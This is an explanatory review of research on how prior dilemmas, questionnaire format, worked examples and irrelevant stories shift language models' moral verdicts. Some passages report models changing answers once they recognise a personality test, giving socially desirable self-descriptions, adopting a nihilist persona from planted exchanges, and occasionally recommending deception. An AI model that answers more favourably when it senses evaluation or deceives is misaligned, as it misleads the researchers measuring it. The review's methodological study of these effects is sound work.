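Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Staircase of Ethics*, built the largest test of moral choices in sequence, with 3,302 dilemmas of five steps each. GPT-4o drafted 5,000 dilemmas, and the researchers discarded about a third. In one, you are short of money and find a wallet full of cash. A stranger then demands it, a distressed person claims it to pay for a child's medical treatment, that person threatens you, and a police officer orders you to hand it over. Each step offers two actions, and three language models labelled each action with the value it expresses, such as care, fairness or loyalty.

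Wu and colleagues gave the dilemmas to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and compared three ways of presenting them.

| Condition | What the model has before it at step 3 | What Wu and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| No history | Step 3 only | Short-term choices that favour care, with little coherence between steps |
| History | Steps 1 to 3 and its own choices at steps 1 and 2 | Values that adapt from step to step but stay coherent over the whole |
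| All at once | All five steps | Consistent but rigid choices, often following one principle such as utilitarianism |

This is the right comparison for finding a context effect, since it gives the same models the same step with and without a history. But Wu and colleagues describe the outcome only in words, with no rate of changed choices, statistical test or breakdown by model, and their detailed results all come from the condition with history. They say this condition comes close to human moral development, although no people answered the dilemmas. Its prompt tells the model to choose "considering all the previous steps and the overall context", so even a measured difference would partly reflect models following instructions.

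The detailed results score each value at each step from −0.5 to +0.5, where 0 means that a model picks the action expressing that value half the time when it is available. Gemini's fairness score rose from +0.026 at step 1 to +0.182 at step 5, which means it went from picking the fairness action about 53% of the time when it was available to 68%. GLM-4-Air's loyalty score fell from −0.232 to −0.314. Claude's sanctity score went from +0.02 to −0.083, which seems to conflict with the claim that every model kept its initial preferences for and against each value. Care stayed between +0.13 and +0.24 throughout.

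The history may not be the cause of these changes. Wu and colleagues designed each step to raise the stakes, so the model faces a different question at step 5 than at step 1. Keeping a stranger's cash is a different choice from defying a police officer, even if the same label covers an option in both dilemmas. A model that saw each dilemma without the earlier ones could produce the same curves. Wu and colleagues leave out the scores without history, which would show how much of each curve comes from the dilemmas themselves.

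The history is also a problem because the story stays the same whatever the model chooses. In the wallet dilemma, step 3 begins with "You decide to find the wallet's owner yourself", even if the model handed the wallet to the stranger at step 2. A model's context can therefore contain both its own choice and a narrative that contradicts it, and a later shift in its verdicts might reflect confusion about the contradiction.

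Wu and colleagues also ordered the steps of their dilemmas only from mild to grave. Theories of the slippery slope, which inspired the design, predict that small compromises make larger ones easier. But in the closest human experiment, the five-case Göttingen series by Wiegmann and colleagues, people who worked up from Switch rejected Push about as often as people who judged it alone. Judgments shifted substantially only when the series began with Push. If models resemble people in this respect, Wu and colleagues tested the order in which earlier judgments have the least effect. They could not simply reverse it, because each step continues the story of the one before.

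## Does it matter whether a moral questionnaire is given in one conversation or item by item?

Researchers can give a model a questionnaire in three ways, the same three that were open to Wu and colleagues for their five-step dilemmas. They can put every item into one prompt, ask the items in successive turns and keep the model's answers in the conversation, or open a new session for each item. The first two are forms of same-conversation administration, and the third is separate-session administration.

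Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, describe software that can give the same questionnaire in all three ways. The table shows what the model has in its context with each method. The last column gives the input length they measured for 16 questions put to one simulated respondent.

| Procedure | In the context at question 10 | Closest human procedure | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
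| One prompt | All 16 questions and answers 1 to 9 | A paper questionnaire | 723 |
| Successive turns | Questions 1 to 10 and answers 1 to 9 | An interview | 8,216 |
| Separate sessions | Question 10 only | Sixteen people who answer one question each | 4,288 |

The human parallels are loose. Someone filling out a paper questionnaire can go back and change an answer, but a model can't revise what it has already written. The sixteen people would also have to think exactly alike, because every session uses the same weights.

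Most studies that give moral questionnaires to language models ask each item in a separate session. The usual questionnaire is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which psychologists use to measure how much weight people give to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. On its 30 scored items, respondents rate either how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong or how much they agree with a moral statement. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) sent one item per request in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* to avoid sequence and order effects. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, for the same reason.

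Asking the items separately avoids order effects but doesn't show how large they would have been. A brief search found no study that gave the same models a moral questionnaire both in one conversation and item by item, though one may well exist. The available comparisons use political surveys and personality tests.

### What changes when items share a conversation

Kreutner and colleagues had ten models play 7,530 respondents to an American election survey and rate, from 0 to 100, how warmly they felt towards various groups. Whether the models got the questions in separate sessions, in successive turns or in one prompt hardly affected the error on individual answers. It had more effect on the spread of answers within each subgroup, such as liberal women of one race. For Llama 3.3 70B, the simulated spread differed from the real one by 14.7 points with separate sessions, 14.2 with successive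 turns and 13.6 with one prompt. The smallest model's gap fell from 27.5 to 18.2 points with one prompt, but Gemma 3 4B did slightly better with separate sessions.

The procedure matters, but its effect depends on the model. The results don't show which procedure gives the truer moral profile, because when a model answers as itself, there is no real respondent to compare it with.

In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a 120-item personality test, either with each item alone or with all earlier items and answers in the conversation. They ran each version three times with small changes and measured the share of items that got the same score every time. For GPT-4 Turbo, including the earlier items and answers raised this share from 54% to 85% when the items were paraphrased between runs, and from 69% to 93% when the answer options were reworded. But it lowered the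 share from 53% to 33% when the instructions were reworded. Including the history raised agreement in most comparisons, though not for every model.

The personality profiles of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo shifted a great deal when their earlier answers stayed in the conversation. The order of the items made little difference to these two models' profiles, but it did change those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, especially when items on the same trait were grouped together. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

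### Recognising the test

A model that sees several items together may infer that it is taking a test. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, studied this with a 100-item test of the Big Five personality traits. They put between 1 and 20 items into each prompt and ran each batch in a new session.

The models' descriptions of themselves became more favorable as the number of items per prompt grew. When GPT-4 went from 1 item per prompt to 20, its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale and its agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41. The average shift across the five traits was 0.82 points, or 1.20 human standard deviations. The shift from 1 item to 10 was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3 and 0.29 for Claude 3 Haiku.

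Salecha and colleagues attribute this to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Better evidence comes from prompts that gave GPT-4 a single item but told it that it was taking a Big Five survey. Its answers shifted about as much as when it saw five items at once. It had no earlier answers to match, so knowing about the test was enough to cause a shift.

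That doesn't account for the whole effect. GPT-4's shift was larger with 20 items than with 10, and in a long batch the model could also be matching its own earlier answers. A tendency to agree with any statement also seems to contribute, because the shift fell to 0.54 standard deviations when every item was worded in the opposite direction.

The MFQ is also well known and covers things people judge each other for, so a similar bias is likely, but its effect on the scores is harder to predict. Almost everyone admires care, while admiration for loyalty, authority and purity depends on the audience. A model that recognises the MFQ might therefore exaggerate the gap between care and the other foundations. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), the model chooses between two statements about different traits that are about equally flattering, a format that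 could help here. A moral version could pair a statement about care with an equally admirable one about loyalty.

### Matching earlier answers and repeating a pattern

A model can also change an answer to make it consistent in meaning with an earlier one. For example, after agreeing that compassion is the most important virtue, it may rate suffering as highly relevant. Or it may repeat a pattern, such as choosing the same letter each time. These effects are easy to confuse because both make the answers look alike.

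Sandhan and colleagues tested how earlier answers influence later ones by writing false answers into the conversation. Their models normally chose option (c), "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", for only two or three of the 120 items. When the researchers recorded (c) as the answer to every earlier item, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo chose it for 30 to 35 items, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it for every item.

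The earlier answers had a strong effect, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model was matching their meaning or copying the letter. Option (c) is the neutral answer, so a respondent who wanted to seem neutral throughout would also choose it every time. Planting "Very Accurate" after items that describe opposite tendencies would be a better test, because a model that kept choosing it would contradict itself.

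### How a scale can look more reliable than it is

Psychologists use Cronbach's alpha to check whether the items on a scale are correlated. For k items with equal variances and an average correlation of r, alpha is k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r). The usual minimum is 0.7, but people's answers on moral scales can fall below it. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.62 for the six care items among Norwegian respondents, which implies an average correlation of about 0.21.

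Suppose a scale has six statements about caring, and a model agrees with each one half of the time when it sees that statement alone. A researcher gives the model the whole scale many times and calculates alpha across the runs. In the last column, three of the six statements are reversed, so disagreeing with them counts as caring.

| How the answers arise | Average correlation (all worded alike) | Alpha (all worded alike) | Alpha (three reversed) |
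|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session for each item | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The model recognises the test in half of the conversations, then gives the caring answer 80% of the time instead of 20% | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| In 60% of cases, a later answer matches the first in meaning | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| In 60% of cases, a later answer copies the first option chosen | 0.44 | 0.83 | −0.94 |

The model gives the caring answer half of the time in every row, so its average score stays the same. In one conversation, however, the scale easily passes the usual threshold for alpha and appears more coherent than it does among Norwegians, even though the model has no settled view on any item. Reversed items can reveal that the model is copying its earlier answers, because alpha becomes negative when scores on the two kinds of item move in opposite directions. They don't reveal whether the model recognizes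 the test or matches its answers by meaning.

The zero in the first row is expected even if the model's values are perfectly coherent, because separate sessions are independent, so the seventh run of one item is uncorrelated with the seventh run of another. Alpha is only informative when respondents differ from each other. Jung and colleagues left it out of their evaluation because nobody has settled what would count as a sample of individuals for a language model. Some researchers assign the model a range of personas instead, but then the result may depend on which personas they chose.

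Long scales make the problem worse. Salecha and colleagues report an alpha above 0.93 across all 100 of their items, although the items cover five different traits. With 100 items, an average correlation of about 0.12 between items is enough to give that alpha, and a weak tendency towards flattering answers could produce such a correlation.

Matching and copying can also make the total score less repeatable while raising alpha. In the invented example, the number of caring answers out of six has a standard deviation of 1.2 between runs with separate sessions. It rises to 2.2 when later answers follow the first 60% of the time, because a chance first answer then affects the rest. At temperature 0 the first answer hardly varies, so following it can make runs more alike. That may be part of why Sandhan and colleagues, who used temperature 0 for most of their tests, usually found more agreement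 with the history than without it.

### Are moral profiles stable on a second test?

Test-retest reliability is how closely a respondent's results agree when they take the same test twice. People's moods change and they remember their answers, so psychologists normally leave some time between the two tests. With a model, a researcher can run the second test immediately in a fresh session.

Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, gave six chatbots 90 short stories about moral violations in each of five rounds. The order of the stories changed every round but was the same for all six chatbots. The chatbots rated how wrong each act was from 0 to 4. The table shows the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from lasting differences between stories rather than from changes between rounds.

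| Model | All 90 stories | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Grok 3 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Claude | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Mistral | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.60 |

Oliver and colleagues also report alphas of 0.84 to 0.94, which are higher because they measure the reliability of the average over all five rounds. They can be calculated from the figures in the table. For GPT-4, 5 × 0.767 / (1 + 4 × 0.767) gives 0.94. A user who asks GPT-4 once gets the reliability of a single round, 0.77. The low figures for loyalty may exaggerate the instability. If a model rates every loyalty story as mildly wrong, its ratings hardly differ between stories, so even small changes between rounds make up a large share of the variation.

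The prompt could have raised the agreement by describing the task as a study of ethical decision-making, which revealed what was being tested, and by telling the chatbots that their answers should reflect consistent patterns of moral reasoning.

Costa and colleagues measured stability with separate sessions. They had 15 models answer the MFQ in the role of 100 different characters, ten times per item, and averaged the standard deviations of the ratings. On the scale from 0 to 5, the average was about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3 for Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3. The models ran at a temperature of 0.1, and these figures would be larger at higher temperatures. The figures also measure only repeatability, so a model that answered 3 to everything would have a standard deviation of zero.

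A model that gives the same verdict each time it sees one prompt may give a different verdict when the prompt changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four models who was at fault in everyday conflicts posted on Reddit. The models changed their verdicts in 4–13% of cases when given the same prompt again. When the researchers changed the structure of the task, for example by moving the instructions, the verdicts from the different structures agreed only 67.6% of the time.

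A stable profile may also be a weak predictor of what a model does. Jung and colleagues compared models' questionnaire scores with the advice the same models gave on realistic dilemmas, and found negative or weakly positive correlations.

### A new chat may not be a fresh session

Clicking "new chat" removes the visible conversation, but the model may still receive other text. If the product's memory feature is on, this may include a note that the user is testing the model's moral foundations. The user's custom instructions, which the product adds to every chat, also remain. If they describe the user as a devout Catholic or ask for blunt answers, they could shift every run in the same direction. The results would then be consistent across runs, and the researcher would attribute to the model a profile that depends partly on the account.

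Oliver and colleagues used clean accounts to avoid this. They couldn't remove the companies' own system prompts, which they list as a limitation. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends using the API rather than chat websites for reliability tests. It also advises researchers to allow for caching, because a model would look perfectly stable if the service returned stored answers. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* warns that a company can update a model without changing its name. A retest a month later may therefore involve a different model.

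### Which procedure fits which question

Separate sessions are the right way to measure how a model answers a particular item, and they provide the baseline for measuring a context effect. Each item needs many runs.

Giving all the items in one conversation suits studies of how a chatbot behaves during a conversation. Sandhan and colleagues argue that researchers should keep the history because real users do. They also found that keeping it brought role-played fictional characters slightly closer to human ratings of those characters. GPT-4 Turbo's average error fell from 6.67 to 6.42, compared with 8.21 for random answers. The order of items should vary between runs, since one early answer can affect many later ones.

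Putting all the items in one prompt most resembles how people fill in a questionnaire, so it suits comparisons with human scores, although the model is then more likely to recognise the test. It is also the cheapest method when each request must include a long description of a simulated person. Kreutner and colleagues recommend it as the default for such simulations, after checking it on the particular model and task.

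To measure test-retest reliability, *A validity-guided workflow* advises giving the complete questionnaire in one run and repeating it in independent sessions, so items share a context within a run but not across runs. A researcher who also asks each item separately can compare the average scores from the two procedures to see how much the rest of the questionnaire changes the answers. For the 30 items of the MFQ, this would take little extra computation.

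## How do earlier cases and worked examples in the prompt influence a verdict?

Programmers often put exemplars, which are cases with their verdicts, into a prompt to show a model what kind of answer they want. In-context learning is the change that exemplars cause in the model's output without changing its weights. A dilemma judged earlier in a conversation has the same form as an exemplar, a question followed by an answer. Researchers have studied exemplars far more than dilemmas in sequence, so that work is the best available guide to how a verdict on Push could change a verdict on Switch.

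### What a model can take from an earlier case

Suppose a context contains Push, the verdict "no", Switch, and then the question of whether pulling the lever is permissible. The probability the model gives to "yes" is an estimate of how likely "yes" is given the whole context, including Push and its verdict.

An earlier verdict can reveal the standard that the answers follow. A "no" to Push is some evidence that whoever gives these answers objects to killing one person to save five, and may object to Switch too. Earlier verdicts can also shift the base rate. If most answers so far are "no", then "no" is a better guess for the next question, whatever the dilemma. The model may also copy a pattern from the context, for example by repeating the latest answer.

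After a single "no" to Push, a stricter standard, a higher base rate of "no", and copying the latest answer would each lower approval of Switch, so the drop alone doesn't show which one caused it. Reversing the second question, as questionnaires do, helps separate these explanations. If it asks whether pulling the lever is *wrong*, a stricter standard makes "yes" more likely, while a higher base rate of "no" or copying makes "no" more likely. Telling the base rate apart from copying takes several earlier cases, such as "yes, yes, yes, no", where the base rate favours "yes" and copying the latest answer gives "no".

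### Majority, recency and calibration

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, four film reviews labelled positive or negative, followed by a new review to label. Reordering the four examples could move the accuracy of the smallest version they tested from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

Part of the cause was majority-label bias, a tendency to favour the most frequent label in the prompt. Recency bias, a tendency to favour labels near the end, could outweigh it. After three positive examples and then one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. In a test of factual questions with four examples in the prompt, the model repeated the answers from the first two about 8 percentage points too often, and those from the last two 14 and 16 points too often.

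A conversation with one earlier dilemma is like a prompt with one example, and a single example can bias a model enough to lower its accuracy. On a task with 14 topic labels, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues found that such drops happened because the model often repeated the example's label.

They also found that these biases mostly shift all the probabilities in one direction, which makes them easy to correct. Their method, contextual calibration, measures the bias by replacing the case with an empty input such as "N/A". After two exemplars, one positive and one negative, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. Calibration divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input and rescales the results to sum to one. With two labels, this subtracts a constant from the log-odds, here ln(0.618/0.382) = 0.48.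 The method improved average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

The same check could work for dilemmas. A researcher could put Push and its "no" into the context, write "N/A" where Switch would go, and measure the lean towards "no". Any lean could not be a judgment about Switch, because the model wasn't given that case. A current chat model may well reply that the case is missing, so the researcher would have to read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly.

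In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found the same sensitivity to example order in models of every size they tested. A good order for one model was not reliably good for another, so a published list of good orders would not fix the problem.

Later work finds that the order of examples still affects accuracy, but less than before. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters, along with GPT-5 nano, on tasks such as sorting news and solving maths problems. They put each of ten sets of examples into ten orders. Accuracy varied by a standard deviation of 2.0 points on average when the same set was reordered, and by 2.3 points when the examples were changed. A standard deviation of 2.0 implies a gap of roughly six points between the best and worst of ten orders, far below the 39 points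 in the most striking result from 2021. Larger models tended to be steadier, but GPT-5 nano was among the more sensitive, and order affected it slightly more than the choice of examples did. Li and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models, and none of their tasks involved moral judgement.

### In-context learning as weighing evidence

Many researchers now describe in-context learning as Bayesian inference. On this view, a model starts with a prior probability for each of several concepts or standards that could underlie the text, and each exemplar is evidence for some of them. The log-odds of a standard after the exemplars equal its log-odds before them plus the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the exemplars are if the standard holds than if it doesn't.

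Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this account on personas that models normally avoid, including a psychopath and a moral nihilist. They asked the model whether it would say a given statement, and wrote the persona's "Yes" or "No" into the model's turn. As they added exchanges, up to 128, Llama 3.1 8B's answers hardly changed at first, then switched rather suddenly to the persona's, then levelled off. The Bayesian formula predicted the model's answers on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98.

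The persona answered "Yes" to half of the statements and "No" to the other half, so a model couldn't have matched it just by favoring one answer. The examples must have conveyed something about the persona's outlook. The answers came from the researchers, not the model, so a model can adopt a moral standard from verdicts it never gave.

The sudden switch follows mathematically if evidence grows more slowly than the number of exemplars, as Bigelow and colleagues assume. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) makes the same assumption. In its model, the log-odds of the new standard start at a negative number b, which represents initial scepticism, and rise as γN^(1−α) with the length N of the context. They reach zero, the tipping point, when N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). If N counts exemplars and we choose b = −3, γ = 1 and α = 0.5 for illustration, the probability of the new standard is 5% with no exemplars,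 12% after one, 27% after four, 50% after nine and 73% after sixteen. A single earlier dilemma would therefore have little effect on a model with a firm view, but a long series could tip it towards the new standard.

A shift towards the more frequent answer can also be a reasonable inference, as when someone who has seen a coin land mostly tails expects more tails. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), models read the results of a series of flips of a biased coin, and their predictions moved towards the coin's true bias. Three flips helped noticeably, though even a hundred didn't bring the predictions all the way there. Dilemmas aren't flips of one coin, however, and three clearly wrong acts in a row are no evidence about whether the fourth is wrong.

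A model may infer a simple rule from earlier cases more readily than a complex one. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) assigns a higher prior probability to simpler prediction strategies, and *Belief or Circuitry?* tests for a similar penalty on complex hypotheses. "The answer is no" is a simpler rule than "do not use a person as a means". If a model favours simplicity in this way, it may learn the crude rule before the moral one from a single "no" to Push. This is a conjecture, since neither paper is about moral cases.

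In the simplest Bayesian account, exemplars are independent pieces of evidence, so their contributions add up to the same total in any order. Zhao, Lu and Li and their colleagues found that order matters, so models depart from this account, perhaps by giving recent exemplars extra weight or by copying them.

### The model's own verdicts and planted ones

The same arithmetic has a less obvious consequence when a model judges dilemmas in sequence. Suppose a model is undecided between a lenient standard and a strict one. Under the lenient standard, it approves of Switch 95% of the time and Push 60% of the time. Under the strict one, it approves of Switch 60% of the time and Push 5% of the time. If the two standards are equally likely, the model approves of Switch 77.5% of the time and Push 32.5% of the time when it judges each case alone.

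Suppose the model judges Push first. It answers "no" 67.5% of the time, after which the strict standard becomes more likely and approval of Switch drops to 70.4%. It answers "yes" the other 32.5% of the time, after which approval of Switch rises to 92.3%. Average approval of Switch over many runs is therefore 0.675 × 70.4% + 0.325 × 92.3% = 77.5%, the same as when the model judges Switch alone. A model that updated perfectly on its own verdicts would show no case-order effect on average, although its two verdicts would be correlated within each run.

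If the experimenter instead writes "no" to Push into every conversation, approval of Switch is 70.4% in every run, a context effect of 7 points in a perfectly coherent model. The two methods differ in the mix of verdicts they put into the context. Planted verdicts therefore measure how strongly a model responds to a given verdict, while the model's own verdicts measure what happens when it judges cases in a row.

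An average shift after the model's own verdicts is therefore more informative, because simple learning from those verdicts generally can't produce it. There are exceptions, since the effects of different verdicts don't average out at temperature 0, and the mere appearance of Push may give a model information about the questioner. Moral studies have tended to use only one kind of verdict. Wu and colleagues kept the model's own choices in their five-step dilemmas, while Bigelow and colleagues wrote the verdicts into the prompt themselves. No study seems to have compared the two directly on moral cases.

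### How far the same push moves different verdicts

Log-odds are useful here because evidence adds to them directly. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures how far evidence moves a model by the change in its log-odds, which, unlike the change in probability, doesn't depend on where the model started. The table shows how a shift of 1.5 in log-odds, up or down, changes the probability from different starting points.

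| Approval before | Log-odds before | Approval after −1.5 | Approval after +1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.96 | 0.998 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

Lowering the log-odds of approval by 1.5 reduces a probability of 0.80 to 0.47, which flips the likelier verdict, but reduces 0.99 only to 0.96. Suppose a model approves of Switch with probability 0.80 and of Push with probability 0.01. If Push lowers the log-odds of Switch by 1.5 and Switch raises those of Push by 1.5, approval of Switch falls by 33 points and approval of Push rises by 3. Someone counting verdicts would report an asymmetric order effect, although the two cases shift each other's log-odds by the same amount.

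The human asymmetry apparently did not arise in this way. In the five-case series by Wiegmann and colleagues, starting with Push instead of Switch lowered approval of Switch by 1.5 in log-odds but changed approval of Push by only 0.2. Among the Italian students studied by Lanteri and colleagues, Push was at the boundary between approval and disapproval, with 48% approving. A shift of +1.5 in log-odds would have raised that to about 81%, which a sample of only 62 students would probably have revealed.

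Models are more likely to produce the artefact because they often give the same verdict almost every time. A researcher who finds that the verdict shifts in only one case should compare the changes in log-odds before looking for a moral explanation. This comparison needs precise estimates for the extreme case, and distinguishing a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.04 takes hundreds of runs unless the provider discloses the probabilities.

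A verdict can be easy to flip for reasons other than nearness to the boundary. The recommendations to deceive that Yuan and colleagues found unstable from one sample to the next also flipped more often than honest ones after a slight rewording or a little random noise in the network. Yet the one model whose reasoning they examined gave more than 90% probability to its final recommendation, whether honest or deceptive. They suggest that deceptive answers occupy a smaller region of the network's internal states, so a small disturbance more easily moves the model out of it. When a model reasons before it answers, the probability at the end of one chain of reasoning can therefore be high even when the verdict is fragile. The share of complete runs that end in approval is a better basis for the log-odds.

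### Exemplars with moral verdicts

*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of prompting four models for moral judgments. One included five examples from the same dataset as the test cases. The table compares it with a prompt that had no examples, on two datasets. In ETHICS, the model judges whether short everyday acts are acceptable. In Scruples, it chooses among five verdicts on who is at fault in conflicts posted on Reddit. The figures are the share of cases in which the model's verdict matched the dataset's label.

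| Model | ETHICS, no exemplars | ETHICS, five exemplars | Scruples, no exemplars | Scruples, five exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.6% | 95.2% | 50.3% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.7% | 93.9% | 54.6% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6% | 91.2% | 34.8% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 87.7% | 91.9% | 49.3% | 58.7% |

Exemplars helped little where most models already agreed with the labels, and more on the Reddit conflicts, where a model has to learn how a particular community assigns blame. This fits the idea that exemplars reveal a standard, as does a further test with Claude. When the exemplars, which now included short explanations, showed only two of the five verdicts ("author" and "other"), accuracy fell from 65.6% to 62.9%, presumably because the prompt no longer showed the other three.

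The best test of majority-label bias in moral judgment in this work used GPT-4.1 on the ETHICS benchmark. Thomas and colleagues replaced the mixed examples in the prompt with five that were either all acceptable or all unacceptable. Accuracy fell from 95.2% with mixed examples to 94.3% with acceptable ones and 94.4% with unacceptable ones. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that GPT-4.1 called about 52% to 53% of the cases unacceptable whichever examples it saw. GPT-3 in 2021 would probably have given the repeated label much more often.

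So five identical verdicts in a row had little effect on the model's verdicts, but ETHICS is a poor test of this effect. GPT-4.1 agrees with about 95% of the labels, so it is probably very sure of most cases, and a shift of 1.5 in log-odds would rarely change a verdict. Thomas and colleagues conclude that diverse exemplars matter more than the exact phrasing of the prompt, but the one-point drop is weak evidence for that because it amounts to between 9 and 17 cases in a single run.

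Thomas and colleagues also used 200 pairs of nearly identical cases, in which a small edit often reverses the right verdict. One pair changes putting shampoo in someone's coffee to putting sugar in it. With mixed exemplars, GPT-4.1 was 2.5 points less accurate on the edited cases than on the originals. With only unacceptable exemplars the gap narrowed to 1.5 points, but only because accuracy fell more on the originals, from 99.0% to 97.5%, than on the edited cases, from 96.5% to 96.0%. Thomas and colleagues suggest that negative examples may prime more cautious judgments that hold up better, though accuracy on the edited cases didn't improve.

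Exemplars may also make a model's verdicts more consistent. The base model used by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues reversed its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas when the two options swapped places, and four targeted exemplars in the prompt appear to have cut this to 2.1%. The rate at which it sided with whichever party narrated a conflict fell from 45.3% to 26.8%. The exemplars helped the model resist two influences that shouldn't affect a verdict, which copying their labels wouldn't do.

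Neither study varied the order of the moral examples or compared one example with five or fifty. We can therefore only guess, from results on film reviews and factual questions, whether a "no" just before the test case has more influence than a "no" four cases earlier.

### Stories that should make no difference

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested text that reveals no standard and contains no verdict to copy. They drew on psychology experiments in which pleasant smells seemed to make people more helpful and lawnmower noise seemed to make them less helpful. The researchers chose 30 short stories, ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant, and rewrote them in the second person. In a pleasant one, you make breakfast on a Saturday and read the newspaper. In a neutral one, you untangle your hair after a party. In an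 unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a train station. The researchers left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from their duties.

Each story came before a moral question, with the word "Later" between them. Most of the questions came from MoralChoice, a set of short scenarios with two possible actions. In its 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly preferable, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. Its 680 high-ambiguity scenarios are real dilemmas, such as whether to grant a relative's wish for assisted suicide. For the low-ambiguity scenarios, the table shows the average probability of choosing the action that follows the moral rule at stake. The last column gives the change in log-odds between no story and an unpleasant one, calculated from these averages.

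| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% | −2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% | −2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% | −1.9 |

Shaw and colleagues report that distractors can shift moral judgments by over 30%. That figure comes from Llama, the smallest of the four models, whose score fell by 29.7 points, or 31% of its starting value, after an unpleasant story. A neutral story lowered the score by about 20 points, so unpleasantness accounts for only about 9. The stories may simply have disrupted Llama's ability to answer the question. Its scores moved towards 50% after every kind of story, and a model that always picked the letter A would score exactly 50%, because the researchers averaged over both orders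 of the answer options. For Qwen, neutral and pleasant stories slightly raised the probability of the better action and only unpleasant ones lowered it, which looks like a real effect of the story's mood.

GPT-4.1's average fell by only about one percentage point, but its shift in log-odds is nearly as large as Qwen's. If the effect was spread evenly over the scenarios, GPT-4.1's average changed little mainly because its verdicts started far from the decision boundary. The averages don't show whether the effect was even, because the same fall would occur if about seven of the 687 scenarios flipped completely and the others didn't change.

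Unpleasant stories had a smaller effect on the high-ambiguity scenarios. The probability of following the rule fell by 4.9 points for Llama, 2.5 for Qwen and about 1 for Gemma and GPT-4.1, and the last two drops weren't statistically significant. This seems to contradict the idea that verdicts near the boundary move most. But the average probabilities without a story, between 56% and 71%, may combine scenarios where the model is nearly certain to follow the rule with others where it is nearly certain not to. It is also unclear which action a bad mood should favour in a real dilemma.

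The second dataset, Norm Bank, contains questions about whether someone else's everyday act is wrong. Shaw and colleagues used 500 of its items and put the story into the system prompt. The table shows the average probability of the answer "It's wrong".

| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.4% | 35.8% | 35.0% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.3% | 75.1% | 79.3% | 83.3% |
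| Qwen3 4B | 11.9% | 16.3% | 16.9% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.0% | 32.2% | 35.5% | 32.8% |

Unpleasant stories made the three small models more disapproving, and Qwen's rate of "wrong" verdicts nearly tripled. GPT-4.1 became slightly harsher after any story, most of all after a neutral one, so the story's mood doesn't explain this shift.

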